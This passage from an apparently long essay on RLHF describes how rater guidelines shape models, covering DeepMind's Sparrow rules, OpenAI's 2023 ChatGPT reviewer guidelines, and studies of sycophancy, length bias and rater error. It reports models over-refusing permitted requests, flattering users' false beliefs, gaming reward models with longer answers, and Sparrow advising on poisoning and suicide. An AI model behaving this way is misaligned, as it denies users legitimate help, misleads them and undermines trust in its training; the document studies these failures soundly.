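| One point above average, one rule at 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| One point above average, three rules at 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The more appealing response beats an average one that follows every rule, even with three likely violations. With one likely violation, it would win if raters preferred it to an average response at least about 55% of the time. Unless the judge is almost certain of a violation, a broken rule only slightly lowers a response's score. LaMDA's safety filter instead removed any response that scored below a cutoff.

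The formula also gives all the rules equal weight, so a threat carries the same penalty as unnecessary repetition. In practice, a threat would probably carry a larger penalty because it would lower the scores for several rules at once, including those on harassment and general harm.

During reinforcement learning, DeepMind used a different formula. It put the preference reward and the ordinary average of the rule scores on a common scale, added them, and subtracted penalties for length and bad formatting. Each of the 23 rules still contributed only one twenty-third of the average.

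### Specific rules against a general one

DeepMind tested whether specific rules were worth using. Raters held 1,078 conversations with the untrained model, sometimes using a version with a less cautious sample conversation to make violations easier. In about half, they tried to get the model to break a particular rule. In the rest, they tried to get it to break the general rule against harmful statements, and the instructions listed the specific harm rules as examples. Two other raters then judged each conversation against every rule.

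Raters agreed with an alpha of 0.37 on whether a conversation broke the general rule. When DeepMind combined their answers on the specific harm rules into one verdict on whether the conversation had broken any of them, alpha was 0.53. The specific rules made judgments more consistent, though 0.53 is still below the usual minimum. Agreement varied by rule and was low for microaggressions, which are subtle by definition.

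Specific rules also helped raters find violations. People who tried to get financial advice out of the model succeeded more often than people who were looking for harm in general, even though the second group could also see the rule on financial advice. Many of them apparently didn't think to try it.

The researchers then compared two classifiers trained on the same 70% of the conversations about specific rules and tested on the other 30%. One took the text of each rule as input and estimated separately whether the conversation broke it, and the researchers used the highest estimate to predict whether the conversation broke any rule. The other gave each conversation a single safety score without using the text of the rules. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen conversation with a violation than to one without. Guessing gives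 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data used | Classifier that reads the rules | Single safety score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier given the rules did better with half the data than the other did with all of it. Needing less data matters when collecting more means asking people to provoke abuse. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from including the rules, because that classifier also learned which rule each conversation had broken, while the other learned only that a violation had occurred. The two also produced their answers in different ways.

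### Harms that no rule covered

The general rule was a useful check on the specific ones. Glaese and colleagues searched 566 conversations (elsewhere they give 540) in which raters had tried to break the general rule, and confirmed that 19, about 3%, showed harms no specific rule covered. They treated 19 as a minimum because they had read only the 36 most likely candidates.

Some of the harms were minor, such as recommending white lies. Others were serious, including five cases in which the model gave advice on killing or poisoning people and three in which it gave advice on suicide. When a user suspected her husband of an affair, the model also told her what he had been searching for on Google, which it had no way of knowing.

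Sparrow's specific rules covered threats and insults but not instructions for poisoning someone. The researchers had not tried to write a complete list, and said the rules would need a lot of work before real-world use. Even so, most people asked to name ways a chatbot could do harm would probably mention helping someone commit murder. Anthropic's raters had no list, and they tried to get help with crime, drugs and violence without being told to focus on them. Both methods depend on people thinking of the dangers, whether they are raters answering an open question or researchers writing a list. DeepMind's raters overlooked financial advice and its researchers overlooked poison, which is a good argument for using both methods.

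### Where Sparrow still broke its rules

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. SiliconANGLE (2022) quotes DeepMind's researchers as saying their original model broke the rules roughly three times as often. The 8% figure covers 18 of the rules and excludes general harm and helpfulness. The raters themselves judged whether they had succeeded.

Training did not help Sparrow follow the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. One of three reasons Glaese and colleagues suggest is that Sparrow often found web pages that supported a forbidden answer. When a user who had been slapped asked how to sue, Sparrow used lawyers' websites to explain how to claim for emotional distress. When pressed on whether women could park, it cited an article saying that men were better at it.

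They also point to the smaller amount of data on these rules. That explanation fits insults and stereotypes, which had about 550 ratings each, better than medical and legal advice. Both of those had more ratings than financial advice, which is not among the five.

Their other explanation is that many raters in the preference task had never done a task that involved the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without knowing it. A rater who doesn't know that Sparrow mustn't give legal advice will reasonably choose an answer about the slap that explains how to sue over one that suggests seeing a lawyer. The preference reward then trains Sparrow to do what the rule reward model penalizes, and under the ranking formula the penalty for one broken rule is small. One of DeepMind's experiments supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a model on preferences alone, raters liked its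 responses much more, but it broke the rules more often.

Showing the rules to everyone who judged responses would have brought back the long list that DeepMind wrote short, separate rules to avoid. Raters trying to apply 23 rules while choosing the best answer would probably have forgotten most of them.

Sparrow sometimes applied its rules too broadly. When asked what the lines on a person's palm mean, it replied that it wasn't human and had no body. It refused to write a short rhyming poem for the same reason, and Glaese and colleagues present this as a case where training removed an ability. Anthropic's open instructions had also produced evasive answers, so specific rules did not by themselves prevent them.

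### Bias that no single answer shows

A rater can tell whether one response contains a stereotype. But if Sparrow rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists, each answer may be acceptable on its own, and the bias appears only across many answers. Glaese and colleagues call this a distributional harm and acknowledge that their rules can't address it.

They measured stereotyping with questions that a model can answer either in line with a stereotype or against it. A score of 1 means the answers always follow the stereotype, −1 means they always contradict it, and 0 means they do each equally often. In one test, the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people's jobs. Reinforcement learning raised the score on that test from 0.06 to 0.10.

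Another test included questions that gave too little information to answer, so the right response was "I don't know". The researchers lowered the model's bias score on these questions the more often it correctly declined to answer. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories, including age and disability.

Much of this increase came from the model answering when it should have declined. The share of correct "I don't know" responses fell from 87% to 65%, so wrong answers nearly tripled, while the bias score only doubled. The trained model therefore guessed much more often, but its guesses seem to have been no more likely to follow stereotypes than before. None of the 23 rules required Sparrow to admit when it lacked the information to answer.

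### Changing the rules later

Glaese and colleagues point out that separate ratings for each rule let developers change the rules' weights, or decide which rule takes priority in a conflict, after collecting the data. For example, developers could penalize threats ten times as heavily as repetition, or drop the rule on legal advice for a law firm's chatbot. They could use the new weights immediately to rank candidate responses, but changing the policy itself would require more training. LaMDA's single safety label had not let developers reweight or drop individual rules, and Anthropic's raters had recorded which response was more harmful but not in what way.

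This flexibility has limits. Glaese and colleagues expected their method to need further work before it could handle hundreds or thousands of rules. Changing weights also doesn't remove violations that raters have rewarded in the preference task.

It also makes it more important who chooses the rules and weights. DeepMind's researchers chose Sparrow's rules themselves, after consulting experts, and wrote that users and affected groups should have more say in future. They warned that the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, and that developers must consider who controls the rules and whether the people affected can see them. Bai and colleagues had raised a similar concern that private companies were creating preference data in an opaque way, and suggested that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could produce it instead.

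## The ChatGPT reviewer guidelines and their publication, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users soon argued about who had decided how it answered political questions. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that OpenAI had asked its raters for answers that were helpful, clear, authoritative-sounding, true and inoffensive. On February 16, 2023, OpenAI published part of the actual instructions, dated July 2022, for the raters, whom it called "reviewers".

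### The complaints

Two weeks earlier, a tweet had shown ChatGPT refusing to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes and then writing one about Joe Biden. It got 29 million views, according to *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (Albergotti, 2023). ChatGPT said it wasn't programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content, as *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) reports, but it called Biden "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, tweeted that this was "a serious concern".

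Right-wing news outlets had collected other examples. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules for answering culture* mentions ChatGPT's refusal to argue for using more fossil fuels, and its answer that using a racial slur is never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. ChatGPT could also be too permissive. Gaumond and Wittes (2023), in *It Was Smart for an AI*, tested its assurance that it wouldn't write offensive content and found that it kept writing bigoted material.

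OpenAI accepted that many of the complaints were valid and that ChatGPT refused both too much and too little. Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised*, described the post as a response to inaccuracies and inappropriate behavior as well as bias, while The Verge thought it was mainly a reply to conservatives. OpenAI released only the guidelines on political and controversial topics, which fits The Verge's explanation better.

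### What raters were told to reward

OpenAI organized the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* around questions a rater might have about "tricky" topics, such as what to do if a user requests inappropriate content. Inappropriate content covered hate speech, harassment, bullying, the glorification of violence, incitement to self-harm, sexual content and "content attempting to influence the political process".

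"Culture war" topics had their own section. Besides naming particular issues, it covered "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle", as Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reports. The main rules were:

| What the user asks for | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate content | Decline with something like "I can't answer that" |
| An answer on a controversial topic | Offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements |
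| An answer to a complex, politically loaded question | Break it into simpler informational questions where possible |
| "An argument for X" | Generally write it, unless it is inflammatory or dangerous |
| An argument for genocide, slavery or terrorist attacks | Don't argue for it "from its own voice", but describing the arguments of historical people and movements is fine |

The assistant was also not supposed to side with a political party or "judge one group as good or bad". Google had given LaMDA's raters a similar rule about parties. But OpenAI's guidelines were more permissive about arguments. The assistant was generally supposed to write a one-sided essay on request unless it was inflammatory or dangerous. The guidelines' example was an argument about fossil fuels, which the assistant was supposed to give "without qualifiers".

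OpenAI defined "inflammatory or dangerous" as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life. This exception was narrow, but one rater might still have applied it to communism and another to colonialism. A rater thinking of deaths from air pollution might even have applied it to fossil fuels if the guidelines' example had not settled that case.

The poem about Trump is harder to classify because the guidelines support two readings. One rater could treat it as a request for "an argument for X" and prefer an answer that complied, while another could see praise for a politician as an attempt to influence the political process and prefer a refusal.

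The advice on arguments also made no exception for false claims. The Verge raised the case of people who believe climate change is part of a natural cycle, and asked whether OpenAI should be the one to separate misinformation from controversy. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's raters to prefer outputs that corrected a false premise in a user's question, but someone who requests an essay arguing that climate change is natural is asking for the false claim itself. If the assistant treats this request like the one about fossil fuels, it will write the essay without a correction.

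### The rater in the assistant's place

OpenAI addressed the guidelines to raters, but most of the sentences are about what "the Assistant" should do. The advice on requests for arguments begins with "you should generally comply" and then switches, in the fossil-fuel example, to saying that the Assistant should comply.

The switch makes sense for a rater who both writes and judges answers. A rater writing a model answer plays the assistant, so "you" and "the Assistant" are the same. When comparing two answers, the rater has to turn the instruction into a preference, for example by choosing an essay on fossil fuels over a refusal. If both answers are essays, and the better-written one ends with a warning about climate change, the rater must decide how much "without qualifiers" matters.

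News reports often left out the training step. Kopytoff wrote that the guidelines showed how chatbots "are programmed to respond", and Rappler reported that the reviewer should "direct" ChatGPT to decline certain requests. Raters could only write or rate answers, which OpenAI then used to train the model. OpenAI compared the process to training a dog.

Albergotti's account, published before the guidelines, was wrong in a different way. He wrote that OpenAI's raters had graded answers on how good they sounded, not on whether they were accurate or said "the right thing". But the guidelines show that raters had rules about what an answer should say, at least on sensitive subjects.

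### Answers given in meetings

The guidelines gave raters only a few broad categories. In weekly meetings with the raters, OpenAI answered some of the questions the guidelines left open. It didn't publish those answers, although raters were supposed to apply them too.

The unpublished answers could have mattered a great deal, even though the published text would have stayed the same. Suppose a rater had asked whether a poem praising a politician counts as an attempt to influence the political process, and OpenAI had replied that it does if the politician is running for office. Raters would then have started to prefer refusals over poems praising candidates. In early 2023 this would have applied to Trump, who had already announced another run for president, but not yet to Biden.

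There's no evidence that OpenAI gave this answer. Albergotti's sources told him that OpenAI had never created a rule or training specifically to avoid discussing Trump. But OpenAI could still have had a general rule about candidates, and the only way to rule that out would be to see what it had told its raters in the meetings.

Raters also influenced OpenAI, which described its work with them as "an ongoing relationship" in which it learned from their expertise. Some of the guidance may therefore have started as a rater's suggestion, though the published document doesn't give the source of any rule.

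### "Bugs, not features"

OpenAI wrote that it had explicitly told raters in its guidelines not to favor any political group, and that any biases that still emerged were "bugs, not features". This is plausible as a statement about intent, because OpenAI also told raters to reward an unqualified argument for fossil fuels, which a company that wanted ChatGPT to favor the left would be unlikely to do.

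The fossil-fuel example's value as evidence depends on when OpenAI wrote it. The document is dated July 2022, but Kopytoff reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines in December, using what it had learned from the launch. If the example was there in July, ChatGPT was refusing a request that OpenAI had specifically told raters to accept, and "bug" is a fair description. If the example was added in December, OpenAI was correcting a gap that users had found. The wording "a user asked for" suggests that a real request prompted the example, which makes December somewhat more likely.

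A model trained under neutral rules could still be biased. Experts cited by The Washington Times (2023) suggested that academic publications and news articles in the training data might explain some of ChatGPT's leftward drift. Raters' politics might also affect how they applied the rules, and OpenAI listed raters' demographics as a potential source of bias.

The reward model could add a bias that no rater had. Albergotti suggests that raters marked down incendiary answers of every kind, and that the model came to associate Trump with them because so much online text about him is hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters judge 200 answers about Trump and 200 about Biden, and correctly mark down the insulting ones, 150 about Trump and 50 about Biden. A reward model that relied only on the name would predict that raters mark down 75% of answers about Trump and 25% of those about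 Biden. A real reward model also uses the rest of the text, but the name could still lower a harmless poem's score enough for a refusal to score higher. Jigsaw's toxicity classifier had learned to penalize the word "gay" in much the same way.

OpenAI could have looked for the source of the bias by showing raters pairs of poems that differed only in the politician's name, then scoring the same poems with the reward model. If the raters treated the two politicians alike and the reward model didn't, the problem would lie in the training. OpenAI published neither ratings nor reward-model scores, so outsiders could only test the finished chatbot. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT's answers often leaned left but were also inconsistent. Such tests can reveal a bias but not whether it came from the original text, the raters or the reward model.

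The word "bug" also suggests a fault that engineers can find and repair, but OpenAI's employees told Albergotti that they couldn't work out why ChatGPT refused certain questions. By promising raters clearer instructions on bias, OpenAI conceded that its wording might be part of the problem. If a vague rule led raters to fall back on their own politics, OpenAI didn't intend the resulting bias, but it was still responsible for the rule.

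Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was blunter than the post. "The system we implemented did not reflect the values we intended," he said in an interview quoted in Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke,' Now OpenAI Co-founder Admits Startup 'Made*. At the South by Southwest festival in March, he said that OpenAI had wanted to "treat all mainstream sides equally" and that people were right to criticize it, according to NAB Amplify. Unlike the promise not to favor "any political group," this goal requires someone to decide which sides are mainstream.

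### Reception

Publishing the guidelines didn't end the suspicion that OpenAI had built a political slant into ChatGPT. Before they came out, the conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov had told Albergotti that ChatGPT's disclaimers seemed "hard coded" and that someone had a "thumb on the scale". A rule against taking sides couldn't settle the question for people who judged OpenAI by ChatGPT's answers. Victor and McLaughlin report in *OpenAI President on Musk Criticism* that Musk soon confirmed he was planning an "anti-woke" rival.

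Other readers were more concerned about who was making the rules. Greenhalgh (2023), in *linkblog*, thought OpenAI had a responsibility to shape ChatGPT's output because it controlled and benefited from the product, but questioned how much influence a single company should have. The Verge compared the problem to the long-running disputes over social media moderation. Both objections would apply even if the rules were perfectly even-handed.

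The published excerpt also explained little of ChatGPT's behavior because it covered only sensitive topics. Users could rarely tell whether an odd answer reflected a rule or a failure of training. When OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* that people would now have "some grounding" for telling intended behavior from side effects. The 2023 excerpt had provided that for only a few cases, such as fossil fuels.

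OpenAI had a reason not to publish all of its guidelines. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, it said it was working to share them transparently while bearing in mind that users might end up "gaming" its systems. That risk is more serious for rules on self-harm or violence, because knowing exactly where the line falls could help someone word a request to get around it. A user has little to exploit in the rule that ChatGPT should describe several views on abortion.

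### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to give raters clearer instructions about bias and about controversial figures and themes. It also said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about the raters. It doesn't appear to have published either the revised instructions or the demographics, although it had described a small sample of InstructGPT's raters the year before. Without the revised instructions, outsiders can't compare the new wording with the old. The demographics would have shown whether the raters came mostly from one country or age group, though not how they applied the rules.

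The post also mentioned possible audits by outside organizations. An auditor with access to the ratings could have checked whether raters had followed the guidelines, which the public couldn't do.

The most prominent promise was customization. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an interviewer in January that users should eventually be able to write a few pages about their values and have the AI follow them. In its post, OpenAI promised to let users define their AI's values "within broad bounds", even if it strongly disagreed with the resulting answers. It also warned that too much customization could lead to "sycophantic AIs" that amplify what people already believe. Brockman told The Information that the company had been too slow to give users this control. OpenAI's later *Intellectual freedom by design* describes more modest controls. Users can ask for more caution, directness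 or empathy, but these settings "don't change the facts".

OpenAI eventually published measurements of bias as well as rules against it. In October 2025 it reported a test on 100 topics, which Briefly's *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on 'bias' in ChatGPT* describes as including both neutral and politically slanted questions. OpenAI found 30% less bias in its newest models than in earlier ones, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher than the second figure. If only 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

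MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, rejected OpenAI's conclusion and pointed to other studies that had found bias in the same generation of models. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defined "bias". OpenAI's test instead looked for specific behaviors, including expressing personal political opinions, covering a contested topic one-sidedly and amplifying a user's emotional political language. The first two closely resemble what OpenAI had told raters to avoid in 2022.

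## What did not pass from the guideline to the model

The source of ChatGPT's political bias was hard to trace partly because guidelines affect the model only through the raters' work. A rater's comparison of answers doesn't record why the rater chose one, which rule took priority or which version of the guideline applied. It can also reflect preferences that no guideline mentioned. A model trained this way doesn't have the guideline's text available when someone asks what its rules are.

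### The reason for a choice

A user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A is "No, it's far too narrow." Answer B is three paragraphs explaining that the wall is visible. The raters' guideline is to prefer accurate, concise answers, as it was in OpenAI's instructions for summaries. One rater picks A because it is correct, and another picks it because it is short.

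Another user asks whether goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Answer C is "Yes, they do." Answer D takes three paragraphs to explain, correctly, that goldfish can remember things for months. A rater who cares most about accuracy would pick D, and one who cares most about brevity would pick C. The labels on the Great Wall comparison don't show whether the model should learn to favor accuracy or brevity.

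Imagine a simple reward model that gives an answer *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being brief. Answer A is both and B is neither, so the gap between their rewards is *a* + *b*. The loss depends only on that gap, so this comparison can't show how to divide the points:

| Points for correct (*a*) | Points for brief (*b*) | Predicted chance that a rater picks A over B | Predicted chance that a rater picks D over C |
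|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three versions fit the Great Wall comparison equally well, but they give different results for the goldfish. Comparisons between long correct answers and short wrong ones would distinguish between them, but raters can only judge the answers they are given.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the data depend on which answers raters compare. It analyzes seven sets of comparisons, including two whose raters had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. For one set, PRISM, researchers had collected answers from 21 different models. These often differed in whether they addressed the question at all, so the comparisons produced data about tone and refusals. For the other, Community Alignment, researchers had asked one model for four answers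 with diverse values. These differed more in content, so the data were about the substance of the answers.

Community Alignment also shows how a preference can mislead when the reason for it is missing. Emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability when a user wants to know about it.

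*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, because developers combine labels from many people anonymously. This can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For instance, a rater who slightly prefers short answers but expects most others to prefer long ones could always pick the shorter answer to pull the result toward brevity.

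### Gaps that raters fill

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that after RLHF, its models sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and sometimes refused harmless requests or hedged too much. It wrote that such unwanted behavior can arise when "instructions to labelers were underspecified".

The GPT-4 Technical Report gives the example of a user who asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 refused to help, which was a mistake because OpenAI classed the request as allowed. A later version advised against smoking, then suggested discount tobacco stores and duty-free shops.

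The report doesn't include the instructions, but a gap in them could easily cause both kinds of error. If raters must mark down help with dangerous products and the guideline doesn't cover tobacco, some raters will prefer a refusal and others will prefer a list of shops. The model's behavior then depends on which raters happened to judge more of these comparisons, and the company may not know that it has left the decision to them.

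OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company reported no experiment comparing models trained under vague and precise instructions. Part of its remedy was to have GPT-4 itself grade answers against written rubrics during training.

Even a careful guideline may have many gaps. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) sorts cases by which of two answers the written principles favor. If the principles all favor the same answer, the rater has nothing to decide. If they conflict, the rater decides which principle takes priority. If none of them favors either answer, as with two harmless poems about autumn, the rater chooses freely, and no known principle can explain the choice.

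*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses these findings, emphasizes that in a large share of the training data, the principles conflict or favor no particular response. Raters also sometimes disagree when all the principles favor the same response. A company's written rules can therefore differ considerably from the ones its raters apply.

When a guideline leaves a gap, raters may have no settled preferences to fill it. Ghafouri and colleagues place judgments on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no real opinion. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more labels from the same kinds of raters wouldn't average it out.

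A company can find some gaps in its guidelines by having several people judge the same example, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested. They kept their own team of raters small so that they could communicate closely with it. That communication probably closed many gaps, but the few dozen raters filled the rest according to their own tastes.

### Agreement with the user

None of the guidelines described so far included an instruction for raters to reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters rewarded it anyway. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and used GPT-4 to record how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, less assertive or closer to the user's beliefs.

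The researchers used these features to predict the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how the responses differ on that feature, and each α is that feature's weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness.

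In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a similar reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

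People also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their mistakes suggest that they couldn't always recognize a convincing falsehood, rather than that they enjoyed flattery. When a company tells raters to reward true answers, they will reward the answers they believe are true, which may include false ones.

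Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added to its input a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful responses. Written instructions could therefore still affect a reward model's judgments when they were included in its input.

Sometimes the user is right and a response should agree. So in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade both how far responses agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Their data came from Anthropic's raters, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of answers.

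In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap varied with the user's claim:

| User's claim | Anthropic's raters | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claim about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
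| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results weaken the claim that raters generally prefer flattery. When a user's moral claim was invalid, Anthropic's raters showed only a small preference for agreement, while Arena's voters showed a large one. A reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement with invalid ones too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that results may vary between datasets because the raters and what they had to judge were different. The prompts and answers also differed, so the study can't show how much of that variation the instructions caused.

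### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that the length of answers can account for most of RLHF's apparent gains. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a small Meta model, Llama-7B, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contained people's comparisons of answers to questions. Stack used votes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites. RLCD contained synthetic pairs of answers, which a model wrote from prompts designed to make one better than the other.

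To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token groups (tokens are words or parts of words) and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, RLHF lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher-scoring answers of similar length. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack.

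Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest, at 1, when an answer is exactly the target length. AI judges preferred answers from the model trained with this reward to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length reward and 63% for ordinary RLHF.

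AI judges may favor long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer on average than those from the model trained on the length formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers instead.

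The preferences favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models exaggerated this. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that it had mostly learned from those comparisons to prefer longer answers.

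### Confident tone

A single overall rating can also hide how little raters notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of raters checked 900 outputs for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and unnecessary refusals. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had much less effect.

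The researchers then produced 1,500 more outputs, telling the models to respond authoritatively in some cases and cautiously in others. Raters couldn't see these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves. Raters missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

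Ratings for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. An assertive tone may make raters like an answer more, or good answers may just sound more confident. But the experiment with hidden instructions shows that tone affects which errors raters find. If raters reward confidence and overlook mistakes, RLHF may teach a model to sound more confident than it should.

Asking about each type of error separately didn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt as an attention check. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, even though their facts were just as true. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their answers to the specific questions. Clear instructions, several examples and trained raters could reduce this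 effect.

### Priorities and exceptions

A guideline can state that one rule takes priority over another, or that a rule has an exception. A reward model gives each response a single score, and it can learn a priority or an exception only from comparisons where applying that priority or exception changed which response the rater preferred.

There may be too few comparisons in which an exception changes the right choice for the reward model to learn it. If there is one in every 200, a model that misses the exception loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own raters' choices about 72% of the time, so engineers looking at overall accuracy would hardly notice the loss, even though the exception might concern the most dangerous requests.

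Combining datasets can also weaken a rule. Movva and colleagues found that in Anthropic's data, complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Developers often train on a mix of datasets, so a model may be trained on contradictory preferences about when to refuse, even if Anthropic's raters followed their instructions.

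Listing the principles behind a set of labels doesn't recover their order of priority. If answer A is shorter and more polite but answer B is more accurate, a majority vote across brevity, politeness and accuracy favors A, while a rule that puts accuracy first favors B. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared letting a language model decide how to weigh a set of principles with taking a simple majority vote across the same principles. The two methods chose the same answer 73% of the time. Rewriting the principles to make them clearer raised this to 78%.

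About a fifth of the choices therefore still depended on how the principles were combined. OpenAI reversed InstructGPT's order of priorities between training and the final evaluation, but a list of only "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" would not have shown this.

### Labels made under old rules

Editing a guideline changes what raters do next, but not the labels they already produced. Consider 1,000 comparisons between a political poem and a refusal to write one. Raters judged 800 of them under a rule that favored refusals and 200 after the company reversed it. If they always followed the rule, the best prediction from the combined data is that raters prefer the refusal 80% of the time. The company would need another 600 labels under the new rule to bring that down to 50%. It could discard the old labels instead, but only if it knew which rule each label reflected.

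Even after fixing the data, the company would have to retrain the reward model and the policy. OpenAI revised its instructions while InstructGPT's raters were working and again after ChatGPT's launch, so its training data probably reflected more than one version.

Relabeling can take little work if a change affects one easily recognizable feature. Movva and colleagues identified up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which a refusal had clearly lost to an unsafe answer, and reversed the labels. A reward model trained on the original data chose correctly on 8.9% of questions in a safety test, where guessing would give 25%. With 1,000 labels reversed, accuracy rose to 46.2%, and results on other tests did not noticeably worsen. A rule with several conditions would be harder to fix this way, because someone would have to judge whether each comparison met them.

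### A model with no text to cite

The early version of GPT-4 refused to help a user find cheap cigarettes and told them it was "programmed" not to explain how to obtain illegal or harmful products. OpenAI presented the exchange as an example of a model refusing too much, even though the refusal sounded like company policy.

A model trained only on demonstrations and ratings can learn to state rules without being given the guideline. A rater who writes a refusal may include a sentence about what the assistant isn't allowed to do. The model can learn that sentence along with the refusal, then repeat it where it doesn't apply. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the habit if raters like refusals that give a reason.

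Asking such a model why it refused is therefore a poor way to find out what its developers wanted. The model may describe its usual behavior accurately, but it has no guideline to check whether its developers intended that behavior or raters rewarded it by accident. It also can't look up an exception before answering.

### Judgments that are hard to write down

Labels can also contain useful information that a guideline lacks. Anthropic relied on this when it gave its raters so much freedom. It would be hard to write clear rules for when a joke is funny or a condolence message sounds sincere, but people can usually choose between two examples.

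Raters can also compensate for bad rules. LaMDA told someone with a kidney infection to see a doctor despite Google's rule against medical advice, perhaps because raters had sensibly accepted similar answers. But the company can't tell from a label whether the rater corrected for a bad rule or misunderstood a good one, so it may not learn that the rule needs changing.

A model may also be able to work out a rule from enough examples, as the agents playing Enduro did when they learned to keep pace with traffic. If this works for more complicated rules, losing the raters' reasons matters less.

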